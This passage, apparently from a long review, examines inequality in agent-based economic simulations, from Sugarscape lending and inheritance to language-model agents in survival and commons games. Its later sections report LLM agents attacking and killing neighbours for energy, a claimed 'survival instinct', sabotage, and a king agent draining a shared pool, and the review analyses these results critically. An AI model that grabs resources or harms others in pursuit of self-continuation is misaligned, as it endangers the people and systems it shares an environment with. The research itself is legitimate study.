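4. On the due date, the borrower repays the loan if it can. If not, it hands over half of its wealth and takes out a new loan for the rest.
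5. If the borrower dies first, the lender takes the loss. If the lender dies first, the borrower owes nothing, unless the inheritance rule is on, in which case the lender's children become the creditors.

Suppose an old agent has 80 units of sugar, and a fertile neighbour has 30 but needs 50. The neighbour borrows 20 for ten ticks at 10%. In the Leicester version, it owes 22 when the loan is due. If it has only 18 by then, it pays 9 and takes out a new loan for the remaining 13.

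Kehoe's formulas would make the terms of this loan quite different. He calculates the total owed by multiplying the interest rate by the number of ticks, which makes the debt 40 instead of 22. His formula for a renewed loan takes half the difference between the debt and the borrower's sugar. On a debt of 22, that leaves 2 units to repay instead of 13, which contradicts his own description of the rule. He also had to guess what makes an agent creditworthy and how much it asks to borrow, because the book defines neither. Results about lending and inequality therefore depend on choices that replicators have had to make themselves.

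In the Leicester version, a hierarchy forms with pure lenders at the top, agents that both lend and borrow in the middle, and pure borrowers at the bottom. An agent can end up in the middle if, for example, it lends its surplus, uses its remaining sugar to have a child, and then borrows to have another before the loan it made falls due. The share of agents at each level seems to stay constant, even when sugar grows back more slowly and the population is sparser.

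Agents can move between levels of the hierarchy even when the levels themselves are stable. Under the rule, agents past childbearing age can't take out new loans, and an agent who borrows at 20 can be a lender at 70. Much of the hierarchy may therefore be only a division between the young and the old. Lenders also have little power over borrowers, since they can't call in a loan early, take over a borrower's cell or demand work in return.

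Interest gives Sugarscape agents their first direct return on savings. However, a larger fortune is harder to lend out, because a borrower asks only for what it needs to have a child and a lender can reach at most four neighbours at a time. The old agent with 80 units needs two borrowers like the one above to lend out half its wealth, and an agent with 800 units would need twenty.

A loan also affects the Gini before anybody has gained or lost. When the old agent lends 20 units, the two agents' sugar holdings go from 80 and 30 to 60 and 50, and their Gini falls from 0.23 to 0.05. If the researcher counts the loan as the lender's asset and the borrower's debt, the Gini stays at 0.23. If nothing else changes, repaying 22 units leaves the agents with 82 and 28 and a Gini of 0.25. Measuring only sugar in hand would therefore make lending appear to reduce inequality greatly until the loans fall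 due.

### Inheritance

When an agent dies under the inheritance rule, its living children share its wealth equally. Kehoe excludes children due to die in the same tick. He divides wealth in whole units, so three heirs to 100 units receive 33 each and one unit disappears. In the Leicester version, children inherit the loans their parents made but not the loans their parents still owed. In Kremer-Herman and Gupta's description, children inherit debts as well, which protects lenders and can leave an heir worse off.

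The effect of inheritance on the Gini coefficient depends on the number of heirs. Suppose an agent dies with 240 units and four others hold 20, 20, 40 and 40.

| What happens to the 240 units | Survivors' holdings | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| They disappear | 20, 20, 40, 40 | 0.17 |
| One agent with 20 inherits everything | 20, 40, 40, 260 | 0.50 |
| All four inherit equally | 80, 80, 100, 100 | 0.06 |

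Inheritance can raise or lower inequality compared with destroying a dead agent's wealth. The Leicester version had more rich agents with inheritance switched on, and the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science describes the change in the distribution as significant. This is evidence for larger fortunes, but the number of rich agents alone doesn't determine the Gini coefficient. The gathering experiment can't serve as a baseline for this comparison because its agents had no children.

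Inheritance matters more for lasting position. In the gathering experiment, every rich agent eventually died of old age, and its sugar disappeared with it. With inheritance, a fortune can outlive its owner and grow beyond what one agent could save in a lifetime. To measure this persistence, researchers have to track the ranks of families rather than individuals, since the parent is dead by the later date.

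Inheritance also weakens the link between wealth and ability. An heir with poor eyesight and a high metabolism can live on its parents' savings long enough to have children of its own, which slows natural selection. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science observed this slowdown in the Leicester version. Epstein and Axtell note the irony that some Social Darwinists who object to transfers to the poor because they interfere with selection don't mention that bequests from the rich to their children do the same.

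### Who survives to be counted

A Gini coefficient usually covers only living agents, so measured inequality can fall when the poorest starve, even though nobody has become better off.

Trade can cause the opposite error. Suppose five agents start a run. Without trade, two starve and the others end up with 10, 20 and 30 units. With trade, all five survive and each ends up with 2 units more, counting the agents that starved as having zero.

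| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Final holdings | 10, 20, 30 (two dead) | 2, 2, 12, 22, 32 |
| Gini of the living | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Gini of all five, with the dead at zero | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gini of the three that survive either way | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The usual measure doubles, although every agent has gained the same amount and two have been saved from starvation. The other two measures fall. Counting the dead as zero works for a fixed group over a fixed period, but in a long simulation with births or replacements, the number of dead would keep growing and push the Gini towards 1.

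One can estimate how much of a rise in the Gini extra survivors could explain. If $m$ additional agents survive with nothing, and the other $n$ agents' holdings stay the same, a Gini of $G$ becomes

$$G' = \frac{nG + m}{n + m}$$

With the Leicester populations of 115 and 130, a Gini of 0.50 would rise to 0.56. With the 25% population increase at the top of the book's range, it would reach 0.60. These are upper limits for this effect, since extra survivors must have at least some sugar and spice. Survival alone could account for a smaller rise, but a larger one would also require changes in what the other agents hold.

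Loans change the count by financing births. These children haven't had time to save, so the age effect from the gathering experiment applies here too. Inheritance keeps some heirs from starving.

Whole runs can also drop out of the average. In the Leicester experiment with reproduction, most populations without trade died out, while most of those with trade recovered. Averaging the Gini over only the surviving runs would compare the fifth or so of runs that survived without trade with nearly all of the runs with trade.

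## Reinvestment: when past gains raise future gains

Two agents that save 5 and 6 units a round, as in Sugarscape, stay at a ratio of 1.2. If they start with equal wealth that grows by 5% and 6% a round, the faster one is about 2.6 times as rich after 100 rounds and 114 times as rich after 500. An agent that reinvests everything and grows at the rate $g_i$ has

$$x_i(t) = x_i(0)\,(1+g_i)^t$$

so the ratio between two agents that start equal is $\left(\frac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)^t$, which has no upper limit.

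| | Ratio after 100 rounds | Richer agent's share | Ratio after 500 rounds | Richer agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 5 and 6 units | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Growing by 5% and 6% | 2.6 | 72% | 114 | 99% |

Compounding increases relative inequality only if growth rates differ. If two agents start with 10 and 20 units and both grow by 6% per round, the ratio between them stays at 2 and the Gini coefficient doesn't change, even though the gap widens from 10 units to about 3,400 over 100 rounds.

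### Features that make gains compound

Whether gains add up or multiply depends on the simulation's rules, sometimes on a single line of code. In Sugarscape, savings earn nothing unless the lending rule is on, and even then an agent can lend to at most four neighbours. If capital instead earns a return in proportion to its size, the number of neighbours doesn't limit an agent's gains.

Tools that raise an agent's yield can increase its harvest once or make its wealth compound, depending on how many it can use. Suppose an agent harvests 4 units a round and can spend 20 units on a tool that adds 1 unit to every later harvest, a return of 5% a round. If it can use only one tool, its harvest rises to 5, and in the long run it is 1.25 times as rich as an agent without a tool. If it can keep buying tools and use them all, its wealth eventually grows by about 5% a round.

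Budgets tied to past profit also compound, as when a firm pays for its next bids out of its last sales. The compounding stops once the firm has the whole market, because a bigger budget can't then bring in more sales.

### Unequal returns in an automating economy

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models 2,000 households that own shares in the capital stock and follow fixed rules for spending and saving. Over 600 periods, machines take over a growing share of the work. Wossnig mainly studies taxes, but the untaxed version is a useful test of compounding because the households earn different returns.

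Each household's return differs from the average by an amount $u$, which changes according to

$$u_{t+1} = 0.92\,u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. In the baseline, $u$ has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across households, a figure that Wossnig takes from research on real household returns. A household that is 5 points above average can expect to be 4.6 points above it in the next period and about 2 points above it after ten. Each period, newcomers with little wealth replace about 2% of the households.

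Wossnig then varied the spread of returns and kept the other settings fixed:

| Standard deviation of returns | Final Gini | Top 1% share | Top 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The baseline starts with a Gini of about 0.6, so inequality fell in the economy with the smallest spread of returns and rose in the one with the largest. The starting distribution therefore can't explain the difference between them. In about 1,150 further runs that varied eight settings at once, the spread of returns, including its interactions with other settings, accounted for about 61% of the variation in the final Gini. The persistence of returns accounted for 24%. Those runs included a wealth tax, so the percentages may differ in the untaxed economy.

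### What keeps one household from owning everything

Without other forces, returns like these would concentrate wealth much further. Suppose all households start equal, reinvest everything, earn no wages and never die. The logarithm of a household's wealth is then roughly the sum of its past returns. If returns follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ and persistence $\rho$, the variance of log wealth after $t$ periods and the resulting Gini are

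$$v_t = s^2\left[\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\,t - \frac{2\rho(1-\rho^t)}{(1-\rho)^2}\right], \qquad G = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{v_t/2}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a standard deviation of 0.05 and 100 periods, this gives:

| Persistence of returns | Gini after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 0 (a new draw every period) | 0.28 |
| 0.92 (Wossnig's value) | 0.90 |
| 1 (the same return for life) | above 0.99 |

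The Gini would be nearly 1 by period 600 at Wossnig's value too. In his economy it settles at 0.63, mainly because households die and because they save from their wages.

Death limits how long a fortune can compound. If every household starts with one unit and its wealth grows by 1.35% a period relative to the average, its wealth takes about 52 periods to double. If 2% of households die and are replaced each period, only 35% live that long. The number of households above a given level of wealth therefore falls to 35% each time that level doubles, which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 1.5. Wossnig finds roughly the same exponent in his simulation. Sugarscape's cap on lifetime savings rules out such a tail.

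Saving out of wages helps the poor catch up. If every household saves 2 units of its wages, this adds 2% to the wealth of a household with 100 units and 0.02% to that of one with 10,000. In Wossnig's model, households save 15% of their wages and use some of the money to buy shares. A market of AI agents has neither wages nor deaths unless the researcher adds an equivalent, such as a fixed allowance per round or regular replacement of agents. Leaving both out makes extreme concentration much more likely, whatever the agents are like.

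The households at the top keep changing even after the Gini settles. With 2% turnover, almost certainly none of the original 2,000 households is left after 600 periods. A household's advantage in returns also halves about every eight periods.

### Who reinvests the income from AI

In another version of the model, a foreign company owns the AI that firms use and charges more for it than it costs to provide. This markup comes to about 13% of the country's output. The company ends up owning about 70% of the capital stock if it reinvests the money in the country, but its share falls to zero if it takes all the money out as goods.

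The comparison shows that the outcome depends heavily on what an owner does with its income. The test isn't perfectly clean, because taking the money out also lowers the country's output to between 70% and 75% of its previous level. Wossnig treats the 70% as an extreme case, because the foreign owner in that version has nothing else to buy. The company that accumulates follows a programmed rule, so the result is about owning AI, not about how an AI system would behave.

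When domestic households own the AI, the Gini is 0.60, up from 0.54 under foreign ownership, but the share of the richest 1% stays at about 17%. The extra income goes to households in proportion to the shares they own, so it widens the gap between owners and non-owners without changing the ratios among owners.

### Agents that learn what to do

Wossnig's households, like Sugarscape's agents, follow rules that a programmer wrote. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) instead had agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, an important step from rule-following agents towards language models. A neural network chooses the agents' actions, and training adjusts it over many runs so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The researchers still write the rules of the world and define the reward, but they don't specify when an agent should gather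 or what it should sell.

Their world, called Gather-Trade-Build, has four agents on a 25-by-25 grid or ten on a 40-by-40 grid. In each run of 1,000 steps, agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses from one unit of each. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the agent's build-skill, which is fixed for the whole run. Every action costs labour: 0.21 for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. An agent with $C$ coins and total labour $L$ has the utility

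$$u = \frac{C^{0.77} - 1}{0.77} - L$$

and its reward at each step is the change in $u$.

Each extra coin adds less utility than the one before, so at some point building more isn't worth the labour. An agent that earns 10 coins per house reaches that point at about 900 coins, even if its materials are free. An agent that earns 30 per house would reach it only above 100,000 coins, more than three times what it could earn by building a house at every step. The reward formula and the agent's assigned skill therefore partly determine how much it tries to accumulate.

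Agents with low building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while those with high building skill learned to buy materials and build. In an example with four agents and no taxes, the most skilled agent became the only builder, worked and earned the most, and ended with the highest utility. All the agents share a single neural network, so none has a greedier disposition than the others. They behave differently only because they observe different things, including their own skill and surroundings.

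Learning can still magnify a difference in skill. Suppose one agent earns 10 coins per house and a more skilled agent earns 30. If each builds 20 houses, they make 200 and 600 coins, a ratio of 3. If the skilled agent learns to build 60 houses while the other still builds 20, they make 1,800 and 200 coins, a ratio of 9.

Zheng and colleagues identify building skill and starting location as the main causes of inequality. The effects of the two are hard to separate in their open map, because each agent's skill determines its starting corner. In another map, divided by water, the researchers can choose which skill levels start in the half with both wood and stone. More importantly, they set the skills and labour costs so that the incomes of trained agents would roughly match the shape of the US income distribution in 2018. Because they aimed for this skew, its appearance is not evidence that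 learning agents concentrate wealth on their own.

Coins earn no interest in this world, but past gains help a little. An agent can't bid more coins than it has, so a penniless builder has to earn some before it can buy materials. This advantage soon runs out, because no bid can exceed 10 coins and an agent can have only five open orders for each material, so 100 coins would cover all of its bids at once. Houses may matter more on a crowded map, since agents can't walk through a house that belongs to someone else.

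### Measuring equality and productivity together

Zheng and colleagues define equality as one minus the Gini coefficient corrected for group size, $1 - \frac{n}{n-1}G$. Productivity is the total number of coins, and one of their measures of social welfare is equality multiplied by productivity. Five agents with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 coins have an equality of 0.5 and a productivity of 20, so they score 10. Five agents with 2 coins each have an equality of 1 and a productivity of 10, so they also score 10.

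A second neural network, the planner, sets tax rates, and the revenue is split equally among all agents. The learned taxes scored higher on this measure than taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version, reported a 16% improvement.

The tax experiments also give some evidence about power. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the most skilled agent bought fewer materials, and prices and trade fell. The two least skilled agents earned too little for that rate to apply to them, but their incomes also fell because they depended on a single rich buyer.

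### Learned saving, with equal and unequal returns

Gather-Trade-Build has little reinvestment, so it can't show what learning agents do with capital that earns a return. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) simulates 20 households with capital, wages and random spells of unemployment. Each period, a household decides what fraction of its wealth to spend, and the rest becomes its capital for the next period. Its reward is the logarithm of its spending, with future rewards discounted by 5% a period.

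When all households earned the same return, the Gini was 0.08 before training and 0.18 after it. Untrained households spent too much to build up any capital, so there was little to be unequal about. Gabriele and colleagues then gave three households a low return, fourteen a middle one and three a high one:

| Productivity of capital (low, middle, high) | Gini after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.18 |
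| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.61 |

In the most unequal case, households with the low return learned to spend almost everything they had, while those with higher returns learned to spend very little. Both choices make sense given the reward, and together they widened the gap that unequal returns had created.

The three poorest households can't account for the whole increase in the Gini to 0.61. Even if they owned nothing, the Gini among the other 17 would have to be at least 0.54. Those 17 have the same productivities in the economy with an overall Gini of 0.33, but there the Gini among them must be well below 0.54. Each household's saving lowers the others' returns, because the return on capital falls as total capital grows. This may have widened the gap between the middle and the top, or the difference may be partly noise from training.

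*JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a much faster program, using 200 households and ten runs for each of eleven levels of dispersion in capital productivity. With equal returns, the average Gini was 0.20. It rose to 0.72 at a dispersion of about 0.4 and then levelled off.

Households started with between 10 and 70 units of capital, spread evenly across that range, which is a Gini of 0.25. In an equal-return run that Montagnani and colleagues describe in detail, poor households learned to spend about 40% of their wealth per period and rich ones only 11%, yet the Gini ended at 0.22. Saving more when rich therefore didn't concentrate wealth in that economy. The large increases in the Gini came when the researchers made returns unequal, and learning then added to them by an unknown amount. Giving households unequal returns while keeping the saving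 policy they had learned under equal ones would measure that amount.

### Successors with language models

Later projects use language models in both of the AI Economist's roles, worker and planner. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is a language model that is given an invented biography and its income and adjusts how much it works, while a planner searches for better tax rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner and reports a better social outcome than under the Saez formula. Both projects study how to tax unequal incomes. When workers have different biographies, differences in how much they work may come from the prompts as much as from the model.

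Experiments with equally skilled agents are better tests of whether learned behaviour alone can create differences. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), identical agents compete under four kinds of market conditions. An agent that happens to win a few early rounds in a rising market gets better at rising markets and then wins more of them, so it is reinvesting experience instead of money. But after 500 rounds, four agents had each specialised in a different condition to a similar degree. Early luck decided each agent's specialty without putting one agent ahead of the rest.

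*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language-model agents. Its index of how firmly agents settle into separate roles reached 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 with complementary skills, so complementary skills added very little.

A better endowment doesn't guarantee dominance. *Economy of Minds* (2026) added a generalist with every tool to a market of language-model agents that each had only some. The generalist didn't take over, and two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each, because the specialists were more precise at their own tasks.

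## Language-model agents that forage, share and attack

A Sugarscape agent moves to the richest free cell in view because a programmer wrote that rule. When a language model picks the move, nobody has specified how much the agent should take, so its behaviour may reveal a disposition of the model. It may also depend on one sentence in the prompt or on how the harness describes the map, and experimenters have had trouble separating these influences.

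### From a movement rule to a written reply

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a Sugarscape-style world on a 30-by-30 grid and published their prompts in full. One step of an agent's life runs as follows:

1. The harness lists what is near the agent, using positions relative to its own. The entry E=(2,0) stands for an energy source two cells to the east.
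2. It adds the agent's energy, age and descendants, any messages from neighbours, and the notes the agent made in its last three steps. A fixed text explains the rules and costs.
3. The language model writes a short summary and its "thoughts and feelings". It then fills in a form with an action, an optional gift of energy, an optional attack, a message and a note to remember.
4. The harness reads the form, carries out the action and deducts its cost.

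An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put or send a message, and 150 to have a child. An energy source yields 50 units. An agent dies if its energy drops below zero.

Unlike agents that follow only the gathering rule, language-model agents can make promises and threats, remember earlier events, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. No programmer has to write a rule for when they should do these things.

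An agent's actions can differ from what it writes. In the sample reply that Masumori and Ikegami print, the agent has 343 units of energy and is within two moves of four energy sources. Walking to any of them would use 4 units and bring in 50. The agent's note to itself mentions "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation", but it stays where it is. Its three earlier notes are nearly identical, so it may have been repeating its own memory. A researcher would count this agent as acquisitive from its words but not from its moves.

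The harness also affects how much an agent gathers. When Masumori and Ikegami drew the surroundings as a map of typed characters instead of listing coordinates, agents collected only a third to a half as much energy. They describe a view of 5 by 5 cells, but their sample prompt lists energy sources three cells away, which would require a view of at least 7 by 7. The model version matters too, because a name such as GPT-4o covers several dated releases. Once a company withdraws a release, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat an experiment that used it.

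### Attacks in a world without food

Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no goal and tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a world with plenty of energy and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally over 1,000 steps. GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming.

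The best-known result comes from a much smaller test, in which two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", it attacked in 16.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt.

These percentages come from very few trials. The paper doesn't give the number, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the averages confirm that there were six. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shared 0.333 times per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816. One trial with two gifts and five with none give exactly those figures, which twelve trials can't produce. The table therefore shows counts out of six. Its last column is from a separate test, in which agents had to cross a strip of poison to fetch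 treasure, and the prompt said the poison would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, default prompt | Shared, "game" prompt | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
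| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, so its true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference as large as five attacks against one would occur about 8% of the time. A model with no attacks in six trials could have a true rate as high as 46%. The framing effect is therefore plausible but not established, and the ranking of the models is even less certain.

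### Instinct or role play

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. They cite GPT-4o's drop in attacks as support, since the model attacked when the danger seemed real but mostly held back when the scenario was only a game.

Role play explains the drop at least as well. A language model writes a fitting continuation of a text, and a story about a starving creature would continue differently from one about someone playing a game, even with the same energy rules. One attacker's message also reads like a line from a story: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Both explanations are consistent with learning from human writing, because a model would learn to play a starving character from the same books.

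The prompt sets no goal, but it contains many hints about survival. It includes a rule that agents die when their energy runs out, an age listed as "steps survived", an option to "attack and kill", and a request for the agent's feelings. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for "kill" in preliminary runs and saw similar behaviour. A stronger test would keep every number the same but describe the energy as, for example, a delivery robot's fuel allowance, and leave out the question about feelings.

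Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and usually refused the poison. This also counts against a general survival instinct, which should make models that kill to stay alive reluctant to die for treasure. Refusing the poison isn't clear evidence of an instinct either, since an agent that expects to die on the way may reasonably conclude it can't deliver the treasure. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive.

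I put more weight on role play and prompt effects for these reasons, though six trials per model can't rule out an instinct in some models. The attacks would still be harmful if they were role play, because the other agent dies either way. But attack rates would then depend heavily on developers' prompts and might change completely from one application to the next. All eight models have newer successors, so the rates in the table aren't estimates for current systems. The three experiments below, all from 2026, include some newer models, but none repeats the two-agent test.

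### A hundred agents with orders to get rich

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to be acquisitive. They put 100 agents on a 20-by-20 grid with sugar and spice for 100 ticks. Half of the agents burn mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so most of them need to trade. When two agents meet, they chat and negotiate a deal, and each then decides whether to honour it. The agents keep trust scores for their partners and rate their own beliefs, such as the importance of self-interest, from 1 to 5.

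In the main comparison, both populations ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and received the same "exploiter" prompt, with the goal "Accumulate maximum resources" and the principle that trust is a liability. For one population, Hsing and colleagues had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of cooperative argument from a different game.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
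|---|---|---|
| Meetings that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan in ticks | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

Agents start with 45 to 85 units of each good, about 130 in total on average. The original agents therefore died with much less than they started with, despite orders to accumulate as much as possible. Most of them starved, so at least one of their two stocks was empty, and anything left was the good they needed less. The fine-tuned agents ended only about 15 units above the starting average. They were three times as rich as the original agents because they traded and lived longer, not because of a stronger instruction to gather.

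The averages also don't show how wealth was distributed. An average of 144.6 could describe 100 agents with similar wealth or a population in which a few were very rich. Hsing and colleagues also compare only one population of each kind. Because agents that trade with one another aren't independent cases, this is closer to a comparison of two runs than of 200 agents.

In a further test, agents began with neutral beliefs and no instruction to exploit anyone. Only 34.8% of their meetings led to a trade, and 75% of them starved. Agents with at most five successful trades raised their rating of self-interest by 1.32 points on average, while those with more than 20 didn't change it. Hsing and colleagues see a vicious cycle in which early rejection makes agents more selfish. That seems likely, but selfish agents would also make fewer deals, and agents that die early have less time to trade. If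 rejection does cause selfishness, finding that poor agents are the most selfish wouldn't show that selfishness made them poor.

### When thinking uses up energy

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in most simulations an agent can write as many as it likes for free. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made their agents pay for them. A reply of $T$ tokens from a model with $S$ billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) costs

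$$C = 0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$$

units of energy. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent with no energy left shuts down until another one donates some.

Suppose two models each write 5,000 tokens in a round and earn 200 for answering an easy question correctly. The model with 4 billion parameters spends 150 and gains 50 overall, while the one with 9 billion spends 225 and loses 25.

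Five small open models played for 30 rounds in each of five runs. Hansen and colleagues told all of them to stay active and to maximise either their own energy or the group's. When told to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones always shut down. Hansen and colleagues then deducted the same amount of energy per token regardless of model size, and no model shut down.

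Dividing energy spent by the price per token gives a rough idea of how much each model wrote per round under the individual goal:

| Model | Average rounds active, price rising with size | Tokens per round, price rising with size | Tokens per round, same price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
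| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10,000 | 10,200 |

Qwen3.5-9B wrote about as much when the energy charge per token tripled, even though its prompt stated the charge and told it to maximise its energy. The other models didn't cut back noticeably either. Qwen3.5-9B's early shutdown therefore came from its habit of writing long replies and the charge the researchers chose. Hansen and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more disciplined when the charge is high, but how much the models wrote looks more like a fixed habit.

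Agents in this set-up never donated under the individual goal. Under the group goal, Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate, mostly to revive the two larger models, and sometimes ran out of energy itself. None of the five models earned as much as it spent under the group goal.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage a job by paying 10 units to cancel its reward. Agents did so only four times, always with Qwen3-8B under the individual goal. This rarity is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage also used up the agent's turn and with it the chance to earn up to 800 units. Recommending a job cost less than sabotage, and under the individual goal, agents more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would make the others split the reward.

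One further variant removed the agents' memory, and another removed the discussion before each choice. Without memory, the share of hard questions that agents attempted under the individual goal rose from 38% to 57%, presumably because they no longer saw their past failures. Without discussion, agents picked the same job 21.0 times per run, up from 12.8.

### A king with access to the commons

In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the question is what happens when one agent can take more than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent that takes $z_i$ and leaves a pool of $P$ after everyone has taken their share earns

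$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P}{4}$$

for that round. Taking one more dollar earns the taker 1/3 and costs it 1/4 through the smaller pool, a net gain of 1/12. Each of the other three agents loses 1/4. The group can take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it, which makes $15 each.

One version has four equal citizens. In another, a boss moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In a third, a king also moves last and can take everything left. Borah ran each version five times with eleven models, including GPT-5, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash. With equal citizens, ten of the models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash did, and seven models never reached round 12.

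GPT-4o mini is the most extreme of the six models in Borah's main comparison. The king's individual earnings below follow from the published averages:

| GPT-4o mini | Equal citizens | With a king |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds before collapse | 12 (no collapse) | 1 |
| Total earnings of the group | 1,032 | 42 |
| Earnings of the best-paid agent | about 258 | about 25 |
| Gini | 0.001 | 0.35 |

The king took about $73 in the first round, which raised its earnings for the round by about 6 and ended the game. It finished with roughly 60% of all earnings, but an ordinary citizen in the equal version earned ten times as much as the king did. The Gini coefficient was 0.35, or 0.46 after correction for a group of four. That level of inequality would look like successful accumulation to anyone who didn't check total earnings.

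In separate quiz questions about the same game, all six models that Borah tested, including GPT-4o mini, answered at least 92% of the time that restraint earns more over many rounds, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain this result. But the king's prompt gives only a formula for "Your Payoff This Month" and sets no goal for the whole game, so some models may have maximised only that month's payoff. GPT-4o's king took around $15 a round until the last one, when it took about $75 and said that the pool no longer needed to regrow, so its earlier restraint looks more like patience than a lack of interest in money.

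Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the leaders, but GPT-5's results don't fit that account well. Its boss and its king both took about 37% of what the others left, yet the pool lasted all 12 rounds under the boss and fewer than four under the king. The other agents' behavior changed more. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8% of their decisions under a boss and in 64% under a king. Their prompt included the king's right to take everything, and in many of its written explanations GPT-5 treated cooperation as pointless under such a ruler, even though the king took about the same share as the boss.

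Borah also tested whether the word "king" explained the result. With neutral labels such as "Agent D", GPT-4o mini still took 98% of what was left and GPT-4o still took 30%, almost the same as before. This wording effect is much smaller than the one Masumori and Ikegami reported, but the test changed only the labels, and the neutral prompt still gave the last agent permission to take everything.

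### Why a tendency to take doesn't establish wealth

The four experiments differ in what they told agents to want, which limits what each can measure.

| Experiment | Stated goal | Evidence about taking | Evidence about holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | None | Attacks and gifts | Energy gathered by single agents |
| Hsing and colleagues | Accumulate as much as possible (main comparison) | Deals made or refused | Average wealth at death |
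| Hansen and colleagues | Stay active and maximise energy | Sabotage, requests for donations | Each agent's energy over 30 rounds |
| Borah | None, but a payoff formula | Amount taken compared with an equal share | Total earnings and their Gini |

The exploiter population and the Energy Society measure wealth, but they can't measure the models' own tendency to accumulate resources, because the prompts tell the agents to gather. The two-agent test and the commons game come closer, and the commons game also has a benchmark for restraint, the $15 share. Neither gives the agent a separate task, though, so there is no required amount to compare its gathering with. GPT-4o kept roaming after it had plenty of energy, which is suggestive, but exploring isn't the same as stockpiling.

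Even an accurate measure of an agent's tendency to attack wouldn't show that the agent ends up rich. In the two-agent test, a killer can hold at most 40 units, and with no food around it will soon die too. Where there is more to win, attacking can make a few attackers very rich and most of them poorer. Suppose an agent starts with 20 units and fights an equally rich opponent in each of five rounds. It has an 80% chance of winning each fight, and the winner takes everything. An agent that wins all five fights holds 640 units, but only 33% do so, and the other 67% die. A researcher who looked only at the richest survivors would conclude that aggression makes agents rich, although the typical aggressive agent ended with nothing.

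## Household wealth in a town of language-model agents

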